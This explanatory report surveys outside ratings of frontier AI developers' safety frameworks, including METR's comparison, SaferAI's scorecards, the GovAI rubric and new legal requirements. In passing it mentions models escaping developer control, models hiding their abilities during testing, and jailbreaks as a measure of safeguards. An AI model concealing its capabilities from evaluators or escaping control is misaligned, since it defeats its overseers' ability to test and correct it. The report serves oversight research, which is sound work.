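# External ratings, scorecards and trackers of AI developers' safety practice

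## What outside raters assess, and who they are

Since 2023, most of the leading AI companies have published documents setting out how they will handle severe risks from their models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control. The companies wrote these documents themselves, at first without a law requiring them. Nonprofits, academics and one independent blogger now grade both the documents and the companies' conduct.

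Outside raters mostly grade frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The raters have no legal power over these companies and work mainly from public material.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks center on an if-then commitment. The company sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, in advance and tests its models against it. It promises to add safeguards or halt if a model reaches the threshold.

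*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces, for example, OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons from the second version of its framework. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not it plans to release it.

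The words "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave the decision with OpenAI. Anthropic's version 2.2 set a similar threshold, which was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, including radiological and nuclear weapons. Both companies promise to act when a model could help a beginner, but readers have to compare the wording closely to tell whether they would act at the same point.

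### From Seoul to twelve frameworks

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) first appeared in August 2024, there were only those three frameworks to compare.

The others came after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. Four more companies signed later. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025: the original three plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of the documents, listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and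 Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). METR did not count the other two because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices.

Signing at Seoul created no legal duty. Anthropic (2026) still called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it released version 3.0 in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, described most of the industry's risk-management initiatives as voluntary but noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

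### What the law now requires

California is one of those jurisdictions. Its governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's own internal use. Developers must review it at least once a year and publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days of any material modification.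 Fines run up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that adheres to it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires signatories to state and justify how much risk they accept, describe the safeguards they would need at each tier of risk, and estimate when their models will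 reach the next tier. Every update to a signatory's framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

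These rules make the wording of a company's commitments matter more, because a regulator can hold the company to a precise promise but a vague one is hard to break. They also make revisions to that wording matter more. Zhu (2026) observes in *Silent Revision* that neither regime requires a company to identify each commitment it has changed. A company can justify a new version in general terms and leave readers to find the weakened clause, and outside raters do some of that work.

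### What a rater can examine

A rater could assess how a company handles the risk of biological weapons in four ways, and the company could do well on one and badly on the other three. The rater could check whether the company's framework sets a threshold for these weapons (its written promise) or whether the company published its test results (public disclosure). It could also find out whether outside specialists tried the model before release (observable conduct), or give the model dangerous requests and count the refusals (model behaviour on tests).

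Written promises are the easiest to compare, because anyone can quote the text and dispute the grade. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French nonprofit SaferAI, score only frameworks, so they cannot rank a company that has not published one. The Future of Life Institute, whose *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a wider range of evidence, found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

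Public disclosure covers what a company reveals about its models and its own workings. The main source is the system card (or model card), which a developer releases with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, in a system card if they choose. Raters also look for whistleblowing policies, incident reports and the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots. A low mark for disclosure is hard to interpret because, as the Future of Life Institute concedes, an outsider often cannot tell whether a company is doing little about safety or just not reporting what it does.

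Observable conduct is what a company has done, such as whether it gave independent testers meaningful access before release, how it responded when its product was linked to a death, and what its lobbyists asked for. The institute draws on journalism and on a 35-question survey of the companies, which five of the nine answered in 2026. It cannot verify the answers and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Judging how far practice departs from promises is a separate and harder problem.

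Tests of model behaviour require less trust in the company, because anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. The institute uses several, including TrustLLM and Stanford's HELM Safety. But benchmarks reveal little about a model's developer. A model may refuse every dangerous request in a benchmark even if its developer has no plan for the next, more capable model. The institute advises treating benchmark results as a floor.

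### Comparisons, rubrics, scorecards and trackers

The raters' output takes four forms, and people often call all of them "ratings".

A descriptive comparison presents policies side by side without grading them. METR sorts excerpts from the twelve frameworks under nine headings, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. Readers can see which companies address a subject and how they word it, but not whether METR thinks the wording is good enough.

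A rubric sets out criteria for grading but doesn't assign grades. Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed one in 2024 with seven criteria, each to be graded from A to F, and left others to apply it.

Scorecards break safety practice into single items, called indicators or criteria, score every company on each, and publish the results. Most group the items into domains and combine them into a total, in which an item's weight is the share it carries. In an early scorecard, researchers writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence checked companies against 42 practices from a British government paper and found that none met more than 82% of them. SaferAI's ratings are also scorecards, as is the site AI Lab Watch, where the independent blogger Stein-Perlman (2025) gave seven companies percentage scores on subjects such as planning and sharing information about risks. Stanford researchers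 run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores disclosure, and have separately scored companies on safety pledges they made to the White House.

Trackers follow changes over time. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs an AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. METR's *Published company policies* collects successive versions of the frameworks, including nine for Anthropic. Zhu used 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks to calculate a silent revision rate, which is the share of material changes to a framework's commitments that the company did not identify in its own account of the revision.

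These categories overlap. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard also serves as a slow tracker, because most of its indicators stay the same from one edition to the next. The raters also use one another's work. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and part of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch, though its own reviewers assign the grades. Agreement between two of these scorecards is therefore not fully independent.

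### The main efforts

Some ratings are much more current than others. The Future of Life Institute published its fourth edition in July 2026 and dates SaferAI's latest update to the same month. It dates AI Lab Watch's last update to September 15, 2025. AI Lab Watch's scores are best read as a historical record, since they predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and everything else the companies did in 2026.

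| Effort | Run by | First and latest edition | Companies | Evidence | Form of result | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Elements, with an index of policies | METR | August 2024; December 2025 | 3 at first, then 12 | Written promises | Comparison, no score | Index maintained |
| Risk-management ratings | SaferAI | October 2024; July 2026 | 12 in the 2025 study | Written promises | Marks out of 5 at first, then percentages | Maintained |
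| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | 2024; September 2025 | 7 | Promises, disclosure and conduct | Weighted percentages | Not maintained |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | December 2024; July 2026 | 9 | All four kinds, plus a company survey | Letter grades from a panel of experts | Maintained |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford researchers | October 2023; 2025 | 13 in 2025 | Disclosure | Yes-or-no indicators, total out of 100 | Periodic |
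| Scoring of White House pledges | Stanford researchers | 2025 | 16 | Disclosure | Yes-or-no indicators, percentages | Single study |
| AI Policy Watchtower | The Midas Project | Running log | Varies | Edits to written policies | Log, no score | Active when Zhu described it in September 2026 |
| Silent revision rate | Zhu | September 2026 | 12 | Framework versions and companies' accounts of changes | Percentage of changes not identified | New in 2026 |

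## Comparing safety frameworks and setting criteria for grading them

### What the twelve frameworks contain

The simplest way to compare safety frameworks is to list what each one contains. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
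| Security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
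| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or third party | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |

All twelve companies describe safeguards, some form of oversight and a way of updating their frameworks. Most gaps are in the elements that would let an outsider tell when a company has to act, such as thresholds, test schedules and conditions for stopping. The rarest element is a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing. Without it, a company could run a weak test and wrongly conclude that a model is below the threshold.

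The companies' frameworks also cover different dangers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular domains rather than only catastrophic ones, so the blanks beside their names partly reflect a different idea of what a framework is for.

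Two companies may set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI and Microsoft both have levels called "High" and "Critical" for biological weapons. A model reaches Microsoft's Critical level if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't include this criterion, but it covers a model that can be connected to laboratory equipment and produce a biological threat without human help. Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which depends on what else an attacker could use.

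*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists six companies whose frameworks indicate that they consider how much risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company reasoning this way could judge a dangerous model acceptable because a rival had already released one just as dangerous.

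### Why METR's table is not a scorecard

Counting the elements in METR's table would give six companies the same score of nine out of nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi. G42 would tie with Google DeepMind even though it lists two threats to monitor and Google DeepMind lists five. In the table, a firm promise to stop also counts the same as one with exceptions.

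METR says it aims to give insight into current practice, and it stresses that each policy reflects a distinct approach to managing risk. To grade the policies, it would have to say what level of protection is good enough. Because it describes them instead, readers can check the quoted passages and judge for themselves whether the protection is adequate.

The table is also partly out of date, since it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), these were promises to pause development unilaterally as a model approached a danger threshold, and some of the newer policies make a pause depend on what competitors do. METR's table lists all four companies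 as having conditions for halting development. A new edition might still do so, because even a policy that makes a pause depend on competitors includes a promise to halt.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), updated that November, shows what a framework written with the new rules in mind could look like. It sets out a hypothetical developer's policy, with a key marking which passages derive from the EU's Code of Practice, which from California's SB 53 and which from neither. The August and November versions appear side by side. The August text has a much more precise threshold than "meaningful" assistance. A model reaches one tier of cyber risk if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. In the November text, the developer runs lighter tests each time a model's effective computing power doubles. METR warns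 that it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels, and does not recommend it apart from the regulatory requirements.

### The seven criteria

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI tried to define a good framework. At the time, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had published frameworks. The researchers hoped that grades would expose weaknesses and push companies to compete on safety. They also wanted regulators to start practising how to assess frameworks, a skill they might soon need, and the public to have some protection against "safety washing", in which a company claims its framework is better than it is.

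Their rubric has seven criteria in three categories. Graders mark the criteria and use 21 narrower indicators to guide their judgment.

| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework, if followed, keep risks acceptable? | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it account for uncertainty? | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
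| Adherence | Feasibility | How difficult are the commitments to meet? | Difficulty; competence; resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Can the people responsible do the job? | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
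| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review; implementation audits |

Credibility is the most demanding criterion. A company needs a plausible chain of reasoning from the threats it has identified, through its thresholds and tests, to safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. It also needs evidence for each step, ideally from experiments or case studies. Expert agreement counts for less, since experts can share a bias. Matching the industry's best practice does not guarantee a good grade, because Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. The evidence requirement alone would keep most grades low, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world as limited.

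Robustness concerns what happens if the company's reasoning is wrong. A company can add safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, or assess a risk in several ways so that it doesn't depend on any one method. It can also imagine worst cases and check whether the framework would handle them. Alaga and colleagues warn that the downsides of such precautions may outweigh the reduction in risk, and tell graders to take this into account.

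The three adherence criteria, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, are about the company more than the text of its framework. Feasibility can conflict with credibility, because safety may require a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build, and a company that promises it may be unable to deliver it. Compliance depends on whether the company has named someone responsible, rewards staff for following the framework and has separate people check that they do. Empowerment includes protection from interference by colleagues with competing interests, such as the team trying to ship a product.

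Alaga and colleagues set a high standard for transparency. They say an outsider should be able to use the framework's description to implement it independently, much as a scientist should be able to replicate an experiment. Their criterion for external scrutiny covers both expert review of the framework's content and audits, perhaps annual, of whether the company follows it.

### From A to F

Each criterion receives one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grades depend on how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement and whether the effort matches the stakes. A framework earns an A if it fully meets the criterion, has only marginal room for improvement and shows effort clearly commensurate with the stakes. It earns a C if it satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement and shows effort "just short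 of commensurate" with the stakes. It earns a D if it satisfies the criterion only partially, needs major improvement and shows too little effort for the stakes.

These tests can produce different grades for the same framework. A framework could cover the core of a criterion, as a C requires, and still need the major improvements that define a D. The rubric has no rule for such cases. Alaga and colleagues published sample grades, but only for five hypothetical frameworks.

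They propose three ways to produce real ones:

- **A survey.** Independent experts from government, academia or civil society grade each criterion and may explain their reasons. The organizers report the average and can show how much the experts disagreed. Ideally more than 20 people take part, though few have the expertise and the form takes time. This is probably cheaper than a Delphi study, but a fixed questionnaire can miss context.
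- **A Delphi study.** Experts complete the survey, see the group's results with anonymous summaries of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then may change their grades. They can repeat the process, and consensus is not required. The discussion exposes experts to arguments they had missed, but they may drift towards the views of prominent colleagues rather than the best arguments.
- **An audit.** Auditors use the same criteria with access to confidential information. They can interview key staff, review financial documents and watch safety tests. Audits take longer, may cost more and depend on the company's cooperation.

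The grading method affects which grades deserve trust. An outside expert can judge transparency by reading the framework, but has little basis for judging whether the safety team has enough staff or can resist pressure from the product team. Alaga and colleagues consider audits particularly useful for assessing credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which make up more than half of the rubric's criteria.

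### Two graders and one passage

The transparency criterion, for example, still leaves a lot of room for honest disagreement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model at the High threshold to have "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe ..." before deployment.

A grader could reasonably give this passage a D. According to Alaga and colleagues, commitments should avoid ambiguous terms and specify pass or fail criteria. The passage has no test for "robust" and no threshold at which OpenAI has minimized a risk "sufficiently". This description alone isn't enough to implement the commitment, and two developers could adopt the same sentence and install very different safeguards.

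Another grader could give it a C. OpenAI defines the biological threshold in some detail and makes clear when safeguards must be in place at both the High and Critical levels. An internal advisory group reviews and approves the scenarios behind the thresholds. This grader would find the core of the commitment understandable and consider the missing standard for safeguards a notable weakness.

Both graders have read the passage carefully and applied the rubric as written. They disagree about whether the missing standard is part of the core. A survey would average their grades and could report the spread. A Delphi workshop might lead them to agree, though perhaps only because one deferred to the other. An auditor might find that OpenAI has a detailed internal standard for "sufficiently", which could raise the credibility grade but should not raise the transparency grade, since the public still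 could not see it.

xAI's framework poses the problem in another form. The company describes quantitative thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage safety. A grader who values precision would reward the numbers, while a grader looking for a commitment would stop at the word "may".

### The limits its creators admit

Alaga and colleagues list several limitations of their rubric. Several criteria are hard to measure objectively, and the middle grades are hard to tell apart, as the OpenAI example illustrates. Few people have the expertise to apply the rubric, so it is difficult to assemble a large panel. The list of criteria is probably incomplete. A company that receives a poor grade learns what to improve but not how, because the rubric contains no example commitments.

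The last limitation is that the criteria are unweighted, although they are unlikely to matter equally. Alaga and colleagues describe a framework that gets an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. If an F counts as 0 and an A as 5, its average is about 3.6, closer to a B than to a C. Yet the framework would fail to keep risks acceptable, despite being clear, well-staffed and thoroughly audited. Partly for this reason, they advise against a single overall grade, but they expect readers to average the grades anyway.

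They suggest a possible formula for anyone who does want a total:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplication solves the problem in the example, because a zero for effectiveness makes the whole product zero. But the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's total by the same amount. Doubling the weight on effectiveness, for instance, doubles every total. To make effectiveness count for more, a rater would have to raise it to a higher power.

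Alaga and colleagues knew of only one earlier set of criteria for judging frameworks. Titus proposed these nine criteria in *Scaling AI Safely*, a 2024 Federation of American Scientists article written when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks. Each is a condition a framework should meet to address the risks of advanced AI robustly. Alaga and colleagues had a similar aim but added levels of quality, so that a grader can distinguish a framework that barely meets a condition from one that meets it well.

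### Berkeley's minimum expectations

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, started from general risk-management standards rather than from the companies' frameworks. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* adapts voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and an international standard to the developers of large AI models. The profile is mainly a guide for those developers, but they also intend it to help evaluators and regulators check whether a company has followed good practice.

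Barrett and colleagues pick out nine high-priority steps and call them the "baseline or minimum expectations". A developer should:

- revisit the other high-priority steps before each major decision to proceed with development or deployment;
- take responsibility for the risks it is best placed to assess and manage;
- set limits on the risk it will tolerate;
- identify foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of the model;
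- identify whether the model could have severe or catastrophic effects;
- use red teams, who attack the model to find its dangerous capabilities and weaknesses;
- track important risks even if nobody can yet measure them;
- apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and staged release;
- report the risks it has identified to people inside and outside the company.

The Berkeley profile also recommends that developers record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. It covers more kinds of harm than most safety frameworks, including disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage, so a company with a strong policy on biological weapons could still fall short of the profile's baseline.

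In April 2026, a Berkeley assessment measured Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. eWeek reported that the four companies followed the practices to varying degrees and that the assessment called for stronger documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in managing models after release. This suggests that even leading developers fell short of practices that Berkeley treats as a minimum, but eWeek gave no scores or company-by-company results that would show which companies fell short or how seriously.

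### Broad criteria and narrow checklists

Berkeley's steps are more specific than "robustness" but still leave a lot to judgment. Raters can go further and break safety practice into items that are almost questions of fact. One such item, from a scoring sheet in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), is whether the company has a dedicated management-level risk committee that meets regularly. Meta scored 25% on it, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI scored zero.

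Items like this are easier to check and to dispute. A company can also tell from them what to do, which it can't from a low grade for robustness. But a company can earn credit for the form of good practice without the substance. The committee item is a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of the risk governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that went from zero to full marks on this item by creating the committee would gain about 1.6 percentage points overall, even if the committee never changed a decision.

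Narrow items can also produce surprising rankings. In the same sheet, xAI scored 40% on decision-making, close to Anthropic's 44% and well above Google DeepMind's 13%. xAI did well because it had named people responsible for particular risks and had procedures for escalating incidents. Those are real strengths, but they are little evidence of whether xAI's thresholds and safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, which is what the credibility criterion is meant to assess.

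Splitting a broad criterion into small items still requires judgment. The companies' marks on the four decision-making items include 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, so someone had to decide how far each company had met each item. Raters also have to choose the items and set their weights. Two graders who might openly disagree about the final mark under a broad criterion may agree on every mark in a checklist, because its designer settled the harder questions beforehand.

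Under the robustness criterion, graders consider whether a company continually reviews its framework and updates it where appropriate. If a checklist had only a yes-or-no item for having an update policy, all twelve companies in METR's table would get full marks, including the four that have since weakened their commitments. A grader using the broad criterion could mark those four down, but would have to argue that the changes made the frameworks worse. SaferAI took the more detailed approach, and its ratings use 65 weighted criteria.

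## SaferAI's ratings of risk management

SaferAI derived its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which it broke into items it could score. The framework combines established practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance with what AI companies were already doing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports the scores of twelve companies. SaferAI released it in December 2025 and later revised it.

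### Risk tolerance, risk indicators and control indicators

Campos and colleagues divide risk management into four parts. A company should identify the risks its models pose, decide how much risk it will accept and how to measure it, put safeguards in place, and make particular people responsible for decisions and for checking them. The second part, which is the least familiar in AI, depends on three terms that Stelling and colleagues define with examples.

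| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The most risk a company will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity | Less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage |
| Key risk indicator | A measurable sign of how high the risk is | A model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, or the abilities of likely attackers |
| Key control indicator | A measurable sign of how well the safeguards work | The share of harmful requests a model refuses, or of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its safeguards) that succeed |

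Suppose a developer will accept less than a 1% chance per year that its model causes more than $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. It works out how such an attack could happen and how much the model would help. It then sets a threshold for the risk indicator, such as the model solving half of a set of hacking challenges meant for professionals, and a matching threshold for the control indicator, such as fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeeding. If the model reaches the first threshold, the developer has to meet the second, or pause development or deployment until it can. It also has to explain why a jailbreak success rate below 1% keeps the risk within its tolerance, and leave a safety margin in case dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly.

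Most safety frameworks pair a capability with a safeguard but lack a risk tolerance, which readers need to judge whether the safeguard is strong enough. A company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't see that level or notice when the company raises it.

Aviation and nuclear power refined their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some harms could be global or irreversible and because a model might hide its abilities during testing. These risks are a good reason to set thresholds in advance. But probability estimates, the most important numbers in the scheme, are also the hardest to produce, because an industry with few accidents has little data to base them on.

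### From 65 criteria to one percentage

SaferAI's 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, one for each part of the framework. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total score, but the weights within it vary.

| Dimension (25% each) | Components and their weights |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%; unknown risks 20%; models of how harm could happen 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance 35%; indicators, thresholds and halting 65% |
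| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%; continuous monitoring 50% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%; advice and challenge 20%; audit 20%; oversight 20%; culture 10%; transparency 5% |

Under these weights, an important promise can have little effect on the total score. The criterion on halting development when safeguards fall short makes up 3.25% of the total, about twice the weight given to having a management-level risk committee. Anthropic scored 50% on the halting criterion for version 2.2 of its policy. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which many readers would consider the core of the policy. Even if SaferAI cut the 50% score to zero, Anthropic's total would fall by only 1.6 percentage points.

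Graders score each criterion on a seven-step scale. The steps are closer together at the ends because SaferAI thinks distinguishing no mention from a brief mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers.

| Mark | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned | xAI writes only that it has "appropriate information security standards" |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it |
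| 25% | Partially addressed | Google DeepMind is "actively researching" how to handle the most advanced misaligned models |
| 50% | Moderately addressed | xAI defines unacceptable misuse as over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but sets no limit for loss of control |
| 75% | Well addressed | Meta describes the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each of its risk areas |
| 90% | Excellent | G42 names the four posts that make up its risk committee |
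| 100% | Highest possible standard | Anthropic sets test intervals both by time and by growth in computing power |

Of the 780 marks SaferAI gave, the only 100% went to Anthropic, for how often it runs its tests. Three of the examples, at 10%, 50% and 75%, are marks for the same criterion, which is whether a company describes its risk tolerance at least in words. Meta scores higher than xAI on this criterion, despite giving fewer numbers, because its descriptions cover every area of risk it tracks.

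SaferAI scores a company higher for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may". In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the version it published that August, xAI said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications, so SaferAI lowered several marks. On some criteria, a company can make up for vague promises by letting a third party verify its work.

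One researcher initially assessed risk identification, analysis and treatment, and a second assessed governance. Two others then reviewed every mark for consistency between companies. For each mark, SaferAI published the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. A company that thinks it deserved 50% rather than 25% can therefore see exactly where it disagrees. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between those two marks isn't always clear.

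They also acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. And because SaferAI reads only the frameworks, it cannot tell whether a company follows its own.

### What SaferAI found

No company reached 50% in any dimension. The last row of the table gives the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion.

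| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
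| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic and OpenAI score well ahead of the rest. G42 comes third with a framework that SaferAI helped to write. Cohere is at the low end of the ratings overall, but it earned the highest mark of any company on one criterion, 75% for ranking harms by likelihood and severity.

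The companies did worst at looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. Nine scored zero for doing this before a model's release, and Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA scored 10% or less. SaferAI wanted to see open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model for surprises instead of working through known threats. Amazon and G42 suggest that their red teams might come across new risks, and NVIDIA may test for "emerging risks", but none of them sets out a process. OpenAI's framework once did, in an early version that included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk. Meta scored 63% for looking for new dangers after release, because it commits to designing new tests when its work with experts reveals new threats.

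For known dangers, few companies explain how a model's abilities would lead to harm. Meta publishes threat scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. xAI lists five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which SaferAI considers the best example in any framework. xAI's framework is much weaker on how the company would prevent such an attack, and xAI scored only 5% for risk treatment, the lowest mark in that dimension.

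No company states its risk tolerance as both a severity and a probability of harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

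Companies do better on security against model theft. Amazon scored 74% on security measures after spending nearly three pages on them and naming its encryption standards. Companies can draw on decades of cybersecurity work for this, but they have much less to draw on for what SaferAI calls assurance processes, which should provide evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so of its own accord. The median score for these was 6%.

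Governance scores were the most uneven. The two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, could each raise their scores by copying the other. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy (75%) but no standing committee to advise management on risk (10%), while OpenAI has the committee (90%) but no such executive (0%). OpenAI and Naver give their boards a clear role in overseeing risk. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit.

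### Why Meta ranks above Google DeepMind

Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind, which surprised some readers because other ratings rank Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the result to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, and to Google DeepMind's heavier use of discretionary phrases. Meta scores much higher on risk modelling, at 41% against 13%, but Google DeepMind makes up nearly all of this difference by covering known risks better, so the two companies finish one point apart on identification.

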